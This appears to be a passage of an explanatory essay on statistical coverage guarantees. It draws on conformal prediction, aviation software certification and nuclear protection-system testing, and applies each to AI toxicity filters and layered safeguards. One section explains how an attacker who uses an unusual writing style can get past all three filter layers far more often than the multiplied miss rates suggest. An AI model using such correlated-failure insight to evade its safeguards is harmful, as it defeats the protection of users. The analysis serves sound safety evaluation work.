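For plants, setting a separate threshold for each species left none with coverage below 50%, but the average list of candidate species grew from 1.57 to 780, too long to help someone identify a flower.

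### Why no method can cover every group

A deployer who distrusts the chosen groups might want a guarantee for every possible group, or even for every individual input. But a filter with a fixed threshold either catches a given text or misses it, so guaranteeing 90% coverage for each individual harmful text would mean catching every one, which is a worst-case guarantee.

Statisticians had already shown that, without assumptions about the distribution, any method that provides such a guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because a finite sample can't rule out that outcomes are quite different at an input it doesn't contain. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility result in a different way.

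Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is feasible, namely coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that holds at least a share δ of the inputs. A procedure can meet this guarantee trivially by aiming for an overall miss rate of αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, that group's miss rate is then at most αδ/δ = α. With this method, 95% coverage in every group holding at least 10% of the inputs needs an overall target of 99.5%, and 90% coverage in every group holding at least 0.1% needs 99.99%.

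Their main theorem shows that no method can do meaningfully better than this. Any method that keeps the promise for all distributions produces intervals whose average length satisfies

> average length ≥ the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ)

Here L(v) is the shortest average length that would give overall coverage v if one knew the true distribution. At c = 1, the expression is the average interval length of the trivial method. Smaller values of c describe variants that sometimes return an empty interval. At c = 0, the variant returns every possible number with probability 1 − α and an empty interval otherwise, which satisfies the coverage guarantee but gives the patient no information.

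A filter with a single threshold misses the harmful texts with the lowest scores. If it misses less than a share δ of all harmful texts, all its misses are among the lowest-scoring share δ. The miss rate in that group is then the overall miss rate divided by δ, so getting it down to α requires getting the overall miss rate down to αδ.

The theorem assumes that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring. People do send identical short prompts, and a tester could count results for those, but long prompts rarely repeat. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) mentions two strong assumptions that would make individual coverage possible, a smooth distribution and a strictly limited set of inputs, but notes that such assumptions often fail. It describes coverage for predefined groups as a pragmatic compromise.

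The theorem does not apply to a fixed list of groups, and Barber and colleagues also worked out how long or complicated the list can be. They measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of examples, no method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data can do better than the trivial one. One such family is the set of all balls, where a ball contains every text within some distance of a central point. In a space with d coordinates, its VC dimension is d + 1, so no useful guarantee is possible for every ball in Llama's 4,096-coordinate representation space with 2,047 examples or fewer. Their result showing that a method can do better requires a VC dimension far below δn/log²n, where δ is the smallest share of inputs a group can hold. For balls holding 0.1% of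 the inputs, that means billions of examples. A guarantee for twenty clusters chosen in advance requires only enough examples in each cluster.

### Pooling groups that behave alike

Ding and colleagues proposed clustered conformal prediction as a compromise between one threshold for all classes and a separate threshold for each. Classes share a threshold if the model's scores on them are similarly distributed. The method splits the calibration data into two parts. It uses the first part to summarize each class's scores by their median and several higher percentiles, then groups classes with similar summaries using a standard clustering algorithm. It uses the second part to set one threshold per cluster. A filter that scores each request separately for fraud, self-harm and other categories could pool its categories in the same way.

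The target coverage holds exactly for each cluster as a whole, but it holds for each class only if all the classes in a cluster have the same distribution of scores. If the distributions differ, a class's coverage can fall below the target by up to ε, the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between any two classes in the cluster. This distance is the largest vertical gap between the two classes' curves, where each curve shows the share of a class's scores below every possible value. If the target is 90% and ε is 0.08, each class is guaranteed at least 82% coverage.

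But a tester has to estimate ε from the same scarce data on rare classes. Ten examples determine such a curve only to within about 0.4 at 95% confidence. Subtracting a possible loss of 40 points from a 90% target leaves a guarantee of only about 50%.

Classes with too few examples to cluster go into a "null" group, where they get the ordinary threshold computed from all the data and no guarantee of their own. At a 90% target, this group contains the classes with fewer than nine examples in the clustering data. At a 99.9% target, the same rule would put every class with fewer than 999 examples there.

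Pooling classes into clusters helps when data are scarce but not extremely scarce. With an average of 20 calibration images per ImageNet class, coverage under clustering differed from the target by 3.9 points per class on average, and the average list had 2.7 labels. The figures were 5.2 points and 1.9 labels with a single threshold, and 5.4 points and 23.0 labels with a separate threshold for each class. Ding and colleagues recommend the single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, and consider separate thresholds a good choice when even the rarest class has at least 100. These results are for a 90% coverage target, which is modest for a safety filter.

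### Clusters learned from the inputs

People named the classes in these experiments. More recent work learns the groups as well, which brings it closer to the toxicity certificate. *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm that arranges inputs on a grid so that similar inputs fall into the same or neighbouring cells. The algorithm needs no labels, and it runs on training data before anyone looks at a calibration score. Because the cells are fixed before calibration, each one can have its own threshold with an exact guarantee, just as a human-defined group can.

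When a cell has too few calibration points, the method also uses points from neighbouring cells, as in clustered conformal prediction. This weakens the cell's guarantee by an amount that depends on how much the cells' scores differ. On ten datasets, this approach reduced the average gap between actual and target coverage across groups by 14.8% but made outputs 3.0% larger. In one experiment on types of forest cover, coverage in a neglected cell rose from 83.6% to 91.4%.

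But the measure behind the 14.8% weights each group by its size, so a group with 0.1% of the inputs and no coverage at all would add only 0.09 points to the gap. The method also can't make up for missing data. When Berthier and colleagues cut the calibration sets of their two smallest datasets to 20 observations, 90.1% of new inputs in one and 83.2% in the other had no finite threshold, even with borrowing from neighbours. Borrowing from more distant cells solved that problem, but with so few observations it meant pooling all the data, which left only the ordinary guarantee on average.

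*Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2026) clusters the internal representations of image and text classifiers and uses the mix of labels in nearby clusters to adjust the model's predictions. In 15 of 16 comparisons, more classes reached their target coverage with this method than with rival methods. However, the method guarantees coverage only on average. Coverage within a region is guaranteed only if the method has recovered the true probability of every label, which nobody can check in practice.

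In *SpeedCP* (2025), coverage holds for the cluster that the algorithm assigns, which may differ from the group that the cluster is supposed to represent. *Inference for Clustering* (2026) treats cluster membership as uncertain and finds that applying standard conformal methods to predicted cluster labels does not give valid coverage of the true labels. If cluster 7 is supposed to represent veiled threats, for example, a certificate can be valid for the inputs assigned to it but still be wrong as a claim about veiled threats.

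The most useful lesson from this work for toxicity filters is to find clusters and measure coverage on separate data. Kezins and colleagues used the same 10,000 records for both. If they had fitted the clusters on half of the records and counted misses in the other half, they could have put a valid bound on each cluster's miss rate. A cluster with 100 records in the second half and no misses would get a bound of 3%.

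Another option is to give every group equal weight in the average. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon adjusted the scores to move toward equal weighting, which cut the number of plant species with coverage below 50% from 421 to 180 and lengthened the average list only from 1.57 to 2.57 species. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) gives a guarantee for the equal-weight average. With 20 clusters, missing one completely would lower this average by up to five percentage points, which a tester would notice. With 1,081 clusters, the drop would be less than 0.1 points, so the average could again hide a cluster with no coverage.

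### The reference class problem

Suppose someone writes a poem in Portuguese asking how to make a poison. The filter catches 99% of harmful requests about poisons, 95% of harmful requests in Portuguese and 60% of harmful requests in verse. This request belongs to all three groups, and there are no data on Portuguese poems about poisons. Although all three figures are correct, we can't work out from them the chance that the filter catches this request.

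Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is a familiar objection to theories that define probability as frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the other main theories of probability either face versions of it or give little guidance on what to believe and do. His partial solution is to make every probability conditional. There is a probability of a miss given that the request is in verse, and another given that it is about poisons, but none for the request on its own. A certificate can do this by naming the group its figure applies to. Hájek concedes that his solution doesn't settle which probability a person should act on.

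A clustering algorithm groups texts by their distance in the model's representation and by settings the user chose, neither of which has anything to do with harm. In the toxicity study, the minimum cluster size for BERT's boxes was 20 times the one for Llama's, so the same ToxiGen statement could belong to a small cluster in one filter and a very large one in the other, although its effect on a reader is the same.

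Every estimate of a miss rate depends on some grouping, which weakens this objection. Putting all harmful texts in one group is also a choice, and a group with only one text is too small to estimate a rate from. A tester can compare groupings by how well they predict failures on new texts. Suppose grouping by topic predicts a 5% miss rate for a large set of requests, while grouping by style predicts 30%. The tester can draw 200 requests from the set and count the misses. If there are 58, or 29%, the topic grouping is wrong about these requests and needs to take account of style.

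By this standard, Ding and colleagues had a better reason for their clusters than closeness in representation space, since they grouped classes by the scores that determine coverage. The comparison can correct predictions about large sets of requests, but it can't supply the one true probability for the Portuguese poem. It also requires enough examples to tell the predictions apart, which a cluster with ten known texts doesn't provide.

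A tester can also use more than one grouping. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides guarantees for overlapping groups, including groups to which an input belongs only with some probability. Barber and colleagues handle overlap by using the most cautious threshold among the sufficiently large groups that contain the input. For the poem, that would probably be the threshold for verse, which would cause more false alarms on harmless poetry.

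Even a grouping that predicts failures perfectly may not reflect how much damage each miss does. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon handled a similar problem with endangered plants by letting the user assign weights to species. They gave 33 species, identified as at-risk from conservation records, up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. This raised coverage for those species but made the lists slightly longer. The developer of a filter could do the same for the most dangerous requests, but would first have to define which requests those are, and couldn't get that definition from an unlabelled cluster.

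## Aircraft software and failure rates too low to test

Aviation regulators rank failures by severity. An aircraft maker lists the ways each system could fail, called failure conditions, and classifies them by their effects before anyone estimates how often they happen. The worst class is "catastrophic", which Sassofia (2023), a training company, defines as causing multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Failures with worse effects must be rarer, and a catastrophic failure must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers neither prove nor measure that rate for their software, although the requirement makes a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests look weak.

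### What the rule requires

Under the current US rule for airliners, reproduced by CustomsMobile, each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". In Europe, according to Sassofia (2024), "extremely improbable" describes failures that nobody expects during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. The US rule gives no number for the phrase. The number comes from guidance by the US Federal Aviation Administration, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the encyclopaedia article *AC 25.1309-1* gives it as less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

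MathPages explains the arithmetic behind the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Each catastrophic failure condition may have at most a 1-in-100 chance of occurring in ten million flight hours. At that rate, an aircraft with 100 such conditions would have about one accident from these causes every ten million hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, any particular condition would have a 6% chance of ever occurring.

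The ban on single failures is a worst-case requirement, although it covers possible failures and not possible inputs. If one broken part could bring down the aircraft, the design is rejected, however reliable the part is. Manufacturers therefore install backups, but a backup can break without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rule partly because the earlier version allowed designs in which one hidden failure plus one more could cause a catastrophe. Since September 2024, manufacturers have had to limit the likelihood of such pairs if either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight.

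The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because so many different things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probabilities. Without a credible input distribution, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The definition of an external "event" that Sassofia reproduces also explicitly excludes sabotage, so the one-in-a-billion figure offers no precedent for dealing with attackers.

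### A development standard with no failure rate

For hardware, engineers can calculate the probability of a system failure from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. The rates come from testing and service records, and they make sense because parts wear out and break at random.

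Software doesn't wear out. Its bugs are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever an input triggers them. Aviation handles bugs through DO-178C, a standard for developing aircraft software that sets requirements according to how severe the effects of a failure could be. Its levels range from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and people other than the author must do more of the checking. Developers also link every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. This work doesn't produce a failure rate, and the standard doesn't assign one to any level.

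One Level A test requirement is thorough but can still miss bugs. Developers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an alarm should sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. Now suppose the software stores altitude in a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767, so 33,000 feet becomes a large negative number. The alarm would sound when the aircraft cruises at that altitude with its gear up, yet all three tests could pass. Other tests required by the standard may well catch this bug, but meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee that it will be found.

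Aviation certification therefore combines a worst-case rule about single failures, calculated probabilities for hardware, and evidence of careful work for software. It does not include a proof that the software behaves correctly on every permitted input. Developers can prove particular properties mathematically, but such a proof covers only what they wrote in the specification.

### A million years of testing

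If good practice doesn't establish a failure rate, one alternative is to measure it by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long that would take.

Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, the average time to failure is

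> θ = 10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

When n copies run side by side, the expected time until r of them have failed is about θ × r/n. Even with r = 1, the smallest possible value, the times are hopeless:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to build more than ten copies, and that a single observed failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

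Their example is ten times stricter than the aviation figure because it allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours rather than one. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the zero-failure bound requires about three billion hours without a failure for 95% confidence. Even an airline fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to accumulate those hours, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

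Developers fix bugs as they find them, and some statisticians hoped to use the resulting trend in failure rates. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and predicts the rate of the latest one. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which the first version of a program failed on 98% of inputs and the sixth on 0.08%. They calculated that if the trend continued and the program handled one input a minute, it would reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after about 17 bug fixes. But finding the last of those bugs would take around 22 billion tests, or 42 years at a thousand times normal speed. The same calculation for five other programs gave between 19 and 66 years. At more typical speeds of 10,000 inputs an hour or more, the permitted failure rate per input is far lower, so the times rise to tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

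Computers have since become much faster, so developers can run far more tests on simulated hardware. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this helps, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle is completely trustworthy. An oracle that misses one failure in a thousand is a minor problem in a test of 3,000 inputs, but in a test meant to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, it might miss the only failure that matters.

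### Three programs that fail together

Engineers reach very low failure rates in hardware by combining parts that are individually much less reliable. Software developers can try the same thing by having separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The system then takes a vote of the versions' outputs, and it fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input.

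Butler and Finelli calculate what this might achieve with three versions that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. Let p be the failure probability per run. If the versions fail independently, the chance that a given pair fails together is p², and there are three pairs. Over an hour of 3,600 runs:

> 3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.08 × 10⁻⁸

Each version alone would fail about once in 280 hours. Voting appears to improve this to about once in 93 million hours, and a tester could measure the one-in-a-million rates within a few weeks of running time. But if the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli put the system's hourly failure probability anywhere between 0 and about 10⁻². Their upper figure is the chance that any of the three versions fails. The system fails only when at least two versions are wrong, so the true maximum is half that, which makes little practical difference.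 Voting does not help if all three teams misread the same sentence in the specification and their programs fail on the same inputs.

Testing can't show whether the versions fail independently. For the system to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, each pair of versions must fail together less often than that, so measuring how often a pair fails together is as hard as measuring the system's failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider the arguments too weak to justify assuming independence without measuring it. Isolated hardware components have separate power supplies and physical causes of failure, whereas programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people find the same things hard.

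The same problem affects layered AI safeguards. Suppose a language model has a filter on incoming requests, training to refuse harmful ones, and a filter on its answers, and each layer misses 1% of harmful requests. Multiplying the three rates gives one miss in a million, so a service that receives 100 harmful requests a day would average one miss every 27 years.

Now suppose that 1% of harmful requests are in an unusual style, and that each of the three layers misses half of these. Each layer can still have an overall miss rate of 1% if it misses about 0.5% of the rest. Even if the layers fail independently within each kind of request, all three miss an eighth of the unusual ones, so an attacker who knows about the style gets through one time in eight. Across all harmful requests, that is one miss in 800, or one every eight days.

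The layers of an AI system probably share more weaknesses than this, because developers often train them on similar examples and sometimes build them from the same underlying model. A layer can also stop working without anyone noticing, which is the kind of hidden failure that the FAA's revised rule addresses in aircraft. If someone switches off the output filter by mistake, the certified miss rate no longer holds, and the true rate is that of the two remaining layers.

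Because the failure rates in question are usually much higher for AI than for aircraft, AI developers can test the whole stack at once, an option Butler and Finelli ruled out for aircraft. If the stack misses none of the harmful requests, the test puts an upper limit on its miss rate without any assumption about how the layers interact. Supporting a claim of one miss in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million harmful requests with no misses. A developer who reports that rate after testing each layer on a few hundred requests is relying mostly on an assumption about how the layers interact.

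### Whether to put a number on doubt

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a conclusion similar to Butler and Finelli's at about the same time. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they considered testing, reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice as evidence for a claimed failure rate. Each kind of evidence runs into a limit as the required rate gets lower. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but one that still falls short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument in a 2011 review.

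They mainly criticized DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. In their view, it amounted to demanding a very low failure probability, accepting that nobody could demonstrate it, and then certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. They acknowledge that some readers called this a caricature. They considered good practice a sensible way to build reliable software, but not evidence that the software has a particular failure rate. The industry had also not collected data that might link the two, such as how often a property that developers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

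Two groups disagree with Littlewood and Strigini. Some practitioners want better methods of assurance but no probabilities for design faults. They think such numbers are impossible to obtain, so demanding them wastes money and creates "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Defenders of the existing standard also accept that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is impossible to demonstrate, and conclude that regulators were right to certify software without such a demonstration.

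Self-delusion is a serious worry. The three-version calculation, for example, turns measurable rates of one in a million into 10⁻⁸ through an assumption that nobody has checked. A manufacturer under pressure to produce a number will be tempted to choose the assumption that produces it. A precise figure can easily hide a weak assumption, as happened when a known harmful record got through despite BERT's certificate of 100%.

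Littlewood and Strigini reply that the doubt exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. The two groups of critics disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about frequencies. Littlewood and Strigini count it as a benefit of the method if a probabilistic argument shows that the grounds for confidence in a flight control system are limited. Regulators can then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less strict requirement. Relaxing the requirement is a political decision about acceptable risk, and they would prefer people to treat it as one.

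This seems the better position, provided the number comes with its assumptions and evidence for each of them. Otherwise the practitioners are right about what will happen. Leaving the number out would have made it harder to see the assumption that the three versions were independent, without making that assumption true.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest that, because careful development and proof aim to remove every bug, it is more accurate to treat them as evidence that the software may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail, than as evidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a program has no bugs, and thinks that if it does have one, it will fail about once in 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times too high. To reach 10⁻⁹, the assessor would have to be 99.999% sure that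 the program has no bugs.

The probability that a piece of software is perfect is more useful when a system has two different layers. For example, an AI agent that can make payments might include a short piece of code that blocks any transfer above a fixed limit. If there is a 1% chance that this code contains a bug, and the agent's other safeguards fail on 1 in 1,000 attempts at an excessive transfer, then the chance that an attempt succeeds is at most 1 in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the code has a bug doesn't depend on the request, so a request that defeats the other safeguards doesn't make a bug any more likely. The assessor's doubts about the two layers must still be unrelated. The argument also requires a layer simple enough to be perfect, and no learned filter for harmful text is close to that simple.

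The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required, which is why nuclear regulators can accept statistical tests for a much less demanding target. Littlewood and Strigini never set a universal limit, although others have credited them with figures such as 1 in 10,000.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

DO-178C assumes that people write requirements and then write code to meet them. This assumption does not hold for machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) explains that the behaviour of a learned component depends mainly on data, while that of ordinary software depends on instructions. A neural network that finds runways in camera images has no line of code for "runway" that an inspector could compare with a requirement. Measuring how many of the code's decisions the tests cover is also nearly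 meaningless, because a single image can exercise almost all of the code.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to fill the gap and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal contains general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them, and public comments closed in March 2026. A second proposal is to adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it would follow in 2026. When Ryan wrote in September, EASA had not yet published the second proposal or responded to the comments on the first.

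For some projects that can't wait for the final rules, EASA already applies its earlier guidance through special conditions, which are requirements written for a novel design. Britain has taken a similar approach. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* explains that the existing specifications for light aircraft don't adequately cover machine learning.

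Developers have to start by defining the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the learned component must work. For a camera that guides landings, one of the examples in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, these conditions might include runway types, light levels and visibility. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that the same description must guide data collection. Unlike a cluster in a toxicity filter, the domain is written by people, so an inspector can ask whether it includes snow-covered runways.

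Within that domain, developers have to show how well the system generalises, meaning how it performs on new data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their data are representative, how they verified generalisation and robustness, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project on ways to meet its guidance. *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, lists a "generalisation guarantee" among its three main topics.

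Such a guarantee is a coverage claim, and a simple version from learning theory shows why it is hard to obtain from training data. If training could have produced any of N different networks, then with confidence 1 − δ:

> true error rate ≤ error rate on n training examples + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The larger N is, the more likely it is that some network fits the training examples by luck. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million training images, the last term is about 3.3, or 330%, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 100%. More refined bounds are tighter, but the simplest remedy is to test the finished network on new images, which reduces N to 1.

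Fresh tests still can't establish a failure rate anywhere near as low as aviation's figure. If a system makes no errors on 10,000 independent images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that limit allows about 11 errors an hour. Engineers can combine many images and cross-check the result against other instruments, so one misread image need not matter. But fog affects a whole series of images at once, so the errors can occur together, as with the three programs that fail together.

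Choosing the test images is also difficult. Slides that EASA published from the research project describe a notable lack of tools for checking whether data are complete and representative, and the difficulty of balancing representativeness with diversity. A representative sample contains very few landings in rare conditions. Adding more of them makes the sample more diverse, but its average error rate then no longer describes ordinary flying. Developers could report a separate failure rate for each condition. Werner finds that EASA gives developers little guidance on how to meet its objectives.

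EASA has not relaxed its safety standards for machine learning. It insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and its page on the proposal states that the new rules should maintain the current level of safety. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal instead restricts the technology, initially limiting how critical an AI system's function can be and barring systems that continue learning in service. A coverage claim of 3 in 10,000 may be good enough for a system that suggests a radio frequency to a pilot who will check it.

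In June 2026, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August, that extends to "advanced automation", where the human user may be in another place or not present at all. If no pilot is there to catch mistakes, the developer has to find some other protection and show that it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the network.

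## Reactor protection software and a tested failure probability

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), accepts tested failure probabilities for the software that runs reactor protection systems, but only for targets far less demanding than aviation's, and only alongside other evidence. A protection system monitors conditions such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down if they go outside set limits. Because operators can't prevent every fault, ONR expects plants to have systems that detect faults and stop them from leading to accidents.

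A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. If a reactor has one demand a year and its protection system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, a failed shutdown happens about once in 10,000 years. Failed shutdowns are this rare partly because demands are rare. A content filter with the same failure probability, on a service with 100 harmful requests a day, would let one through about every 100 days.

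### The limit of 1 in 10,000

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, called one failure per 10,000 demands the best rate anyone could justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system. It said that demonstrating this rate at 99% confidence would take about 50,000 tests with no failures. The zero-failure bound gives 46,050 tests, so the guide rounded up. At the same confidence, 50,000 tests with no failures would support a slightly better rate of about one failure per 10,900 demands.

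The current edition, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), puts the number of tests at about 46,000 and keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000 for any single computer-based safety system. It allows that better software engineering could one day justify a lower figure. ONR scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026.

The guide also gives 7,000 tests for the same failure probability at 50% confidence. Analysts use such "best estimates" in models of a whole plant's risk, where a cautious figure for one part would distort the comparison with the others. For judging the protection system itself, ONR wants 95% to 99% confidence. At 99%, 7,000 tests without a failure support a claimed failure probability of only about 1 in 1,500.

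Operators also need a robust justification to claim 1 in 10,000. Without one, the guide limits the claim for a computer-based system to about 3 failures in 10 demands. The justification should rest mainly on what ONR calls deterministic methods, such as design rules and code analysis, with statistical tests in support. A review for ONR by the ATLAS Consortium, a group of risk analysts, likewise concluded that no single method could estimate software reliability accurately.

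To run more tests, researchers at the University of Bristol, who helped develop statistical testing for nuclear software, have proposed running the software on many simulated computers at once. According to the university's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, this could break the limits that other researchers have proposed. But 460,000 tests without a failure would support a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 only if the model of real demands and the oracle were both good enough for that claim, which Littlewood and Strigini doubted.

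### ONR's conditions

The tests must be drawn at random from a model of the demands the plant would produce, with common demands appearing more often than rare ones. Kuball (2024), of the power company EDF, describes statistical testing in the same way. One test must not affect another, so the system must start each test in the same state. ONR accepts the method only for systems that act on demand, not for those that control something continuously.

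The tester also needs a trusted oracle, and ONR warns that building one can be difficult. A shutdown signal is easy to detect, but to judge whether it came on time, the tester must know when the simulated plant crossed its limit and how much delay the design allows.

The software must be the finished version, configured exactly as it will be in the plant. If a test reveals a failure, the developer has to correct it and test the new version. The zero-failure bound implies that a correction after 40,000 clean tests resets the count to zero, because those tests were run on a different program.

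Two other bodies of evidence must accompany the tests. One, which ONR calls "production excellence", shows that the developer followed recognised standards from specification to installation. For the other, a team independent of the supplier checks the final software, preferably by different methods. If this team finds a significant number of faults, ONR expects the developer to correct them and to search for similar faults elsewhere, because the faults cast doubt on the process that produced them. A developer who only adds each newly discovered miss to a content filter's training data is correcting faults without doing this search.

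For the most important safety functions, ONR wants a backup that works differently. If a plant needs two different systems and one is computer-based, the other should not be. The 2023 guide says that whether two complex computer systems can be shown to fail independently "remains an open question despite significant research". It allows two computer-based systems as a special case that needs its own detailed justification.

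The guide also says that when several less rigorously assessed systems each reduce a risk a little, the combined claim should be no better than about 1 in 10. If ONR applied this rule to three AI safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful requests, the developer could claim 1 miss in 10 for the three together, even though multiplying their miss rates gives one in a million.

### Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

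The Sizewell B reactor needed protection that would fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. Showing this by testing, with 99% confidence, would have taken about 46 million tests without a failure. The plant instead has two protection systems, and ONR's 2023 guide gives typical claims of 1 in 1,000 for the primary and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. Multiplying these gives the required figure if the systems fail independently. The argument for independence relied on the secondary system being simple hardware with no software, so it could not have the same software fault as the primary.

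The computer-based primary system therefore has the weaker of the two claims, ten times weaker than ONR's limit would allow. It still went through extensive checks. The 2008 guide mentions dynamic testing, which runs the system on test inputs, and MALPAS, a tool that analyses code without running it.

EDF and the reactor's designer, Areva, disagreed with the regulator, ONR, over the number of tests for Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in south-west England. The companies proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and suggested investigating a further 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, from 2011, replied that the regulator still expected 50,000. Passing all 5,000 tests would have supported a claimed failure probability of about 1 in 1,100 at 99% confidence. EDF's 2017 safety report, which the University of Bristol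 quotes, proposed 50,000 tests on the final software release.

ONR had wider concerns about how much the design relied on computers. According to ONR, EDF and Areva responded by lowering the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems and adding a safety system that doesn't use computers. Power Technology reports that EDF has also hired the engineering company Atkins to evaluate the protection software independently.

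In March 2024, ONR (2024) found that functional tests of version 1 of the protection system were under way in Germany, although version 2 was effectively the one for delivery. Even a perfect run of statistical tests on version 1 would not have counted towards the delivered version's failure probability. The non-computerised system was at a similar stage that year. ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53101* (2024) describes testing version 2.0 of this system as a way to reduce risk before the full tests of version 2.1.

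### Ten thousand simulated demands in Idaho

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) carried out such testing for the US nuclear regulator, as reported in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*. They tested the control system of an experimental water loop in a research reactor in Idaho. If the loop overheats or loses pressure, the water can boil, which in this reactor raises the power. The system has to trigger a shutdown before that happens.

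To model the demands, the researchers started from an existing risk analysis of the reactor. It listed combinations of component failures that could cause such an event, with an estimated frequency for each. They took the 200 most frequent combinations, which accounted for about 99% of the expected total of roughly one event a year, and drew 10,000 samples from them in proportion to frequency.

The risk analysis might specify that a valve had closed, but not how quickly. The researchers therefore defined 13 categories of failure effect and drew the missing details at random, such as a closing time between 15 and 45 seconds for one valve. A simulation of heat and coolant flow then calculated the temperatures, pressures and flow rates for every tenth of a second. Another computer turned these values into electrical signals, fed them to the real control hardware and software, and recorded when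 the shutdown signal came.

The first run of 10,000 tests produced 964 early shutdowns, 27 late ones and one apparent failure to shut down. The researchers had trouble explaining these results. They removed artificial noise from the signals, calibrated the equipment more carefully and ran the same 10,000 scenarios again. The second run produced 16 early shutdowns and 45 late ones.

All 45 late shutdowns involved the same type of temperature signal, which suggested a measurement problem. The researchers found small inaccuracies in the equipment that converted the signals. After correcting for these, they found that all 45 shutdowns fell within the time limit, and they counted no software failures. Their limit was also stricter than the design's, which allowed 1.13 seconds for this type of shutdown. Even before the correction, 44 of the 45 took a second or less.

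Chu and colleagues counted no failures in 10,000 tests. Assuming beforehand that every possible failure probability was equally likely, they estimated the average failure probability at 1 in 10,000, which was the system's reliability goal. But their 95% upper bound was 3 in 10,000, and at the 99% level ONR prefers, it would be about 4.6 in 10,000. If they had counted the late shutdowns as failures, the average would have been 46 in 10,000.

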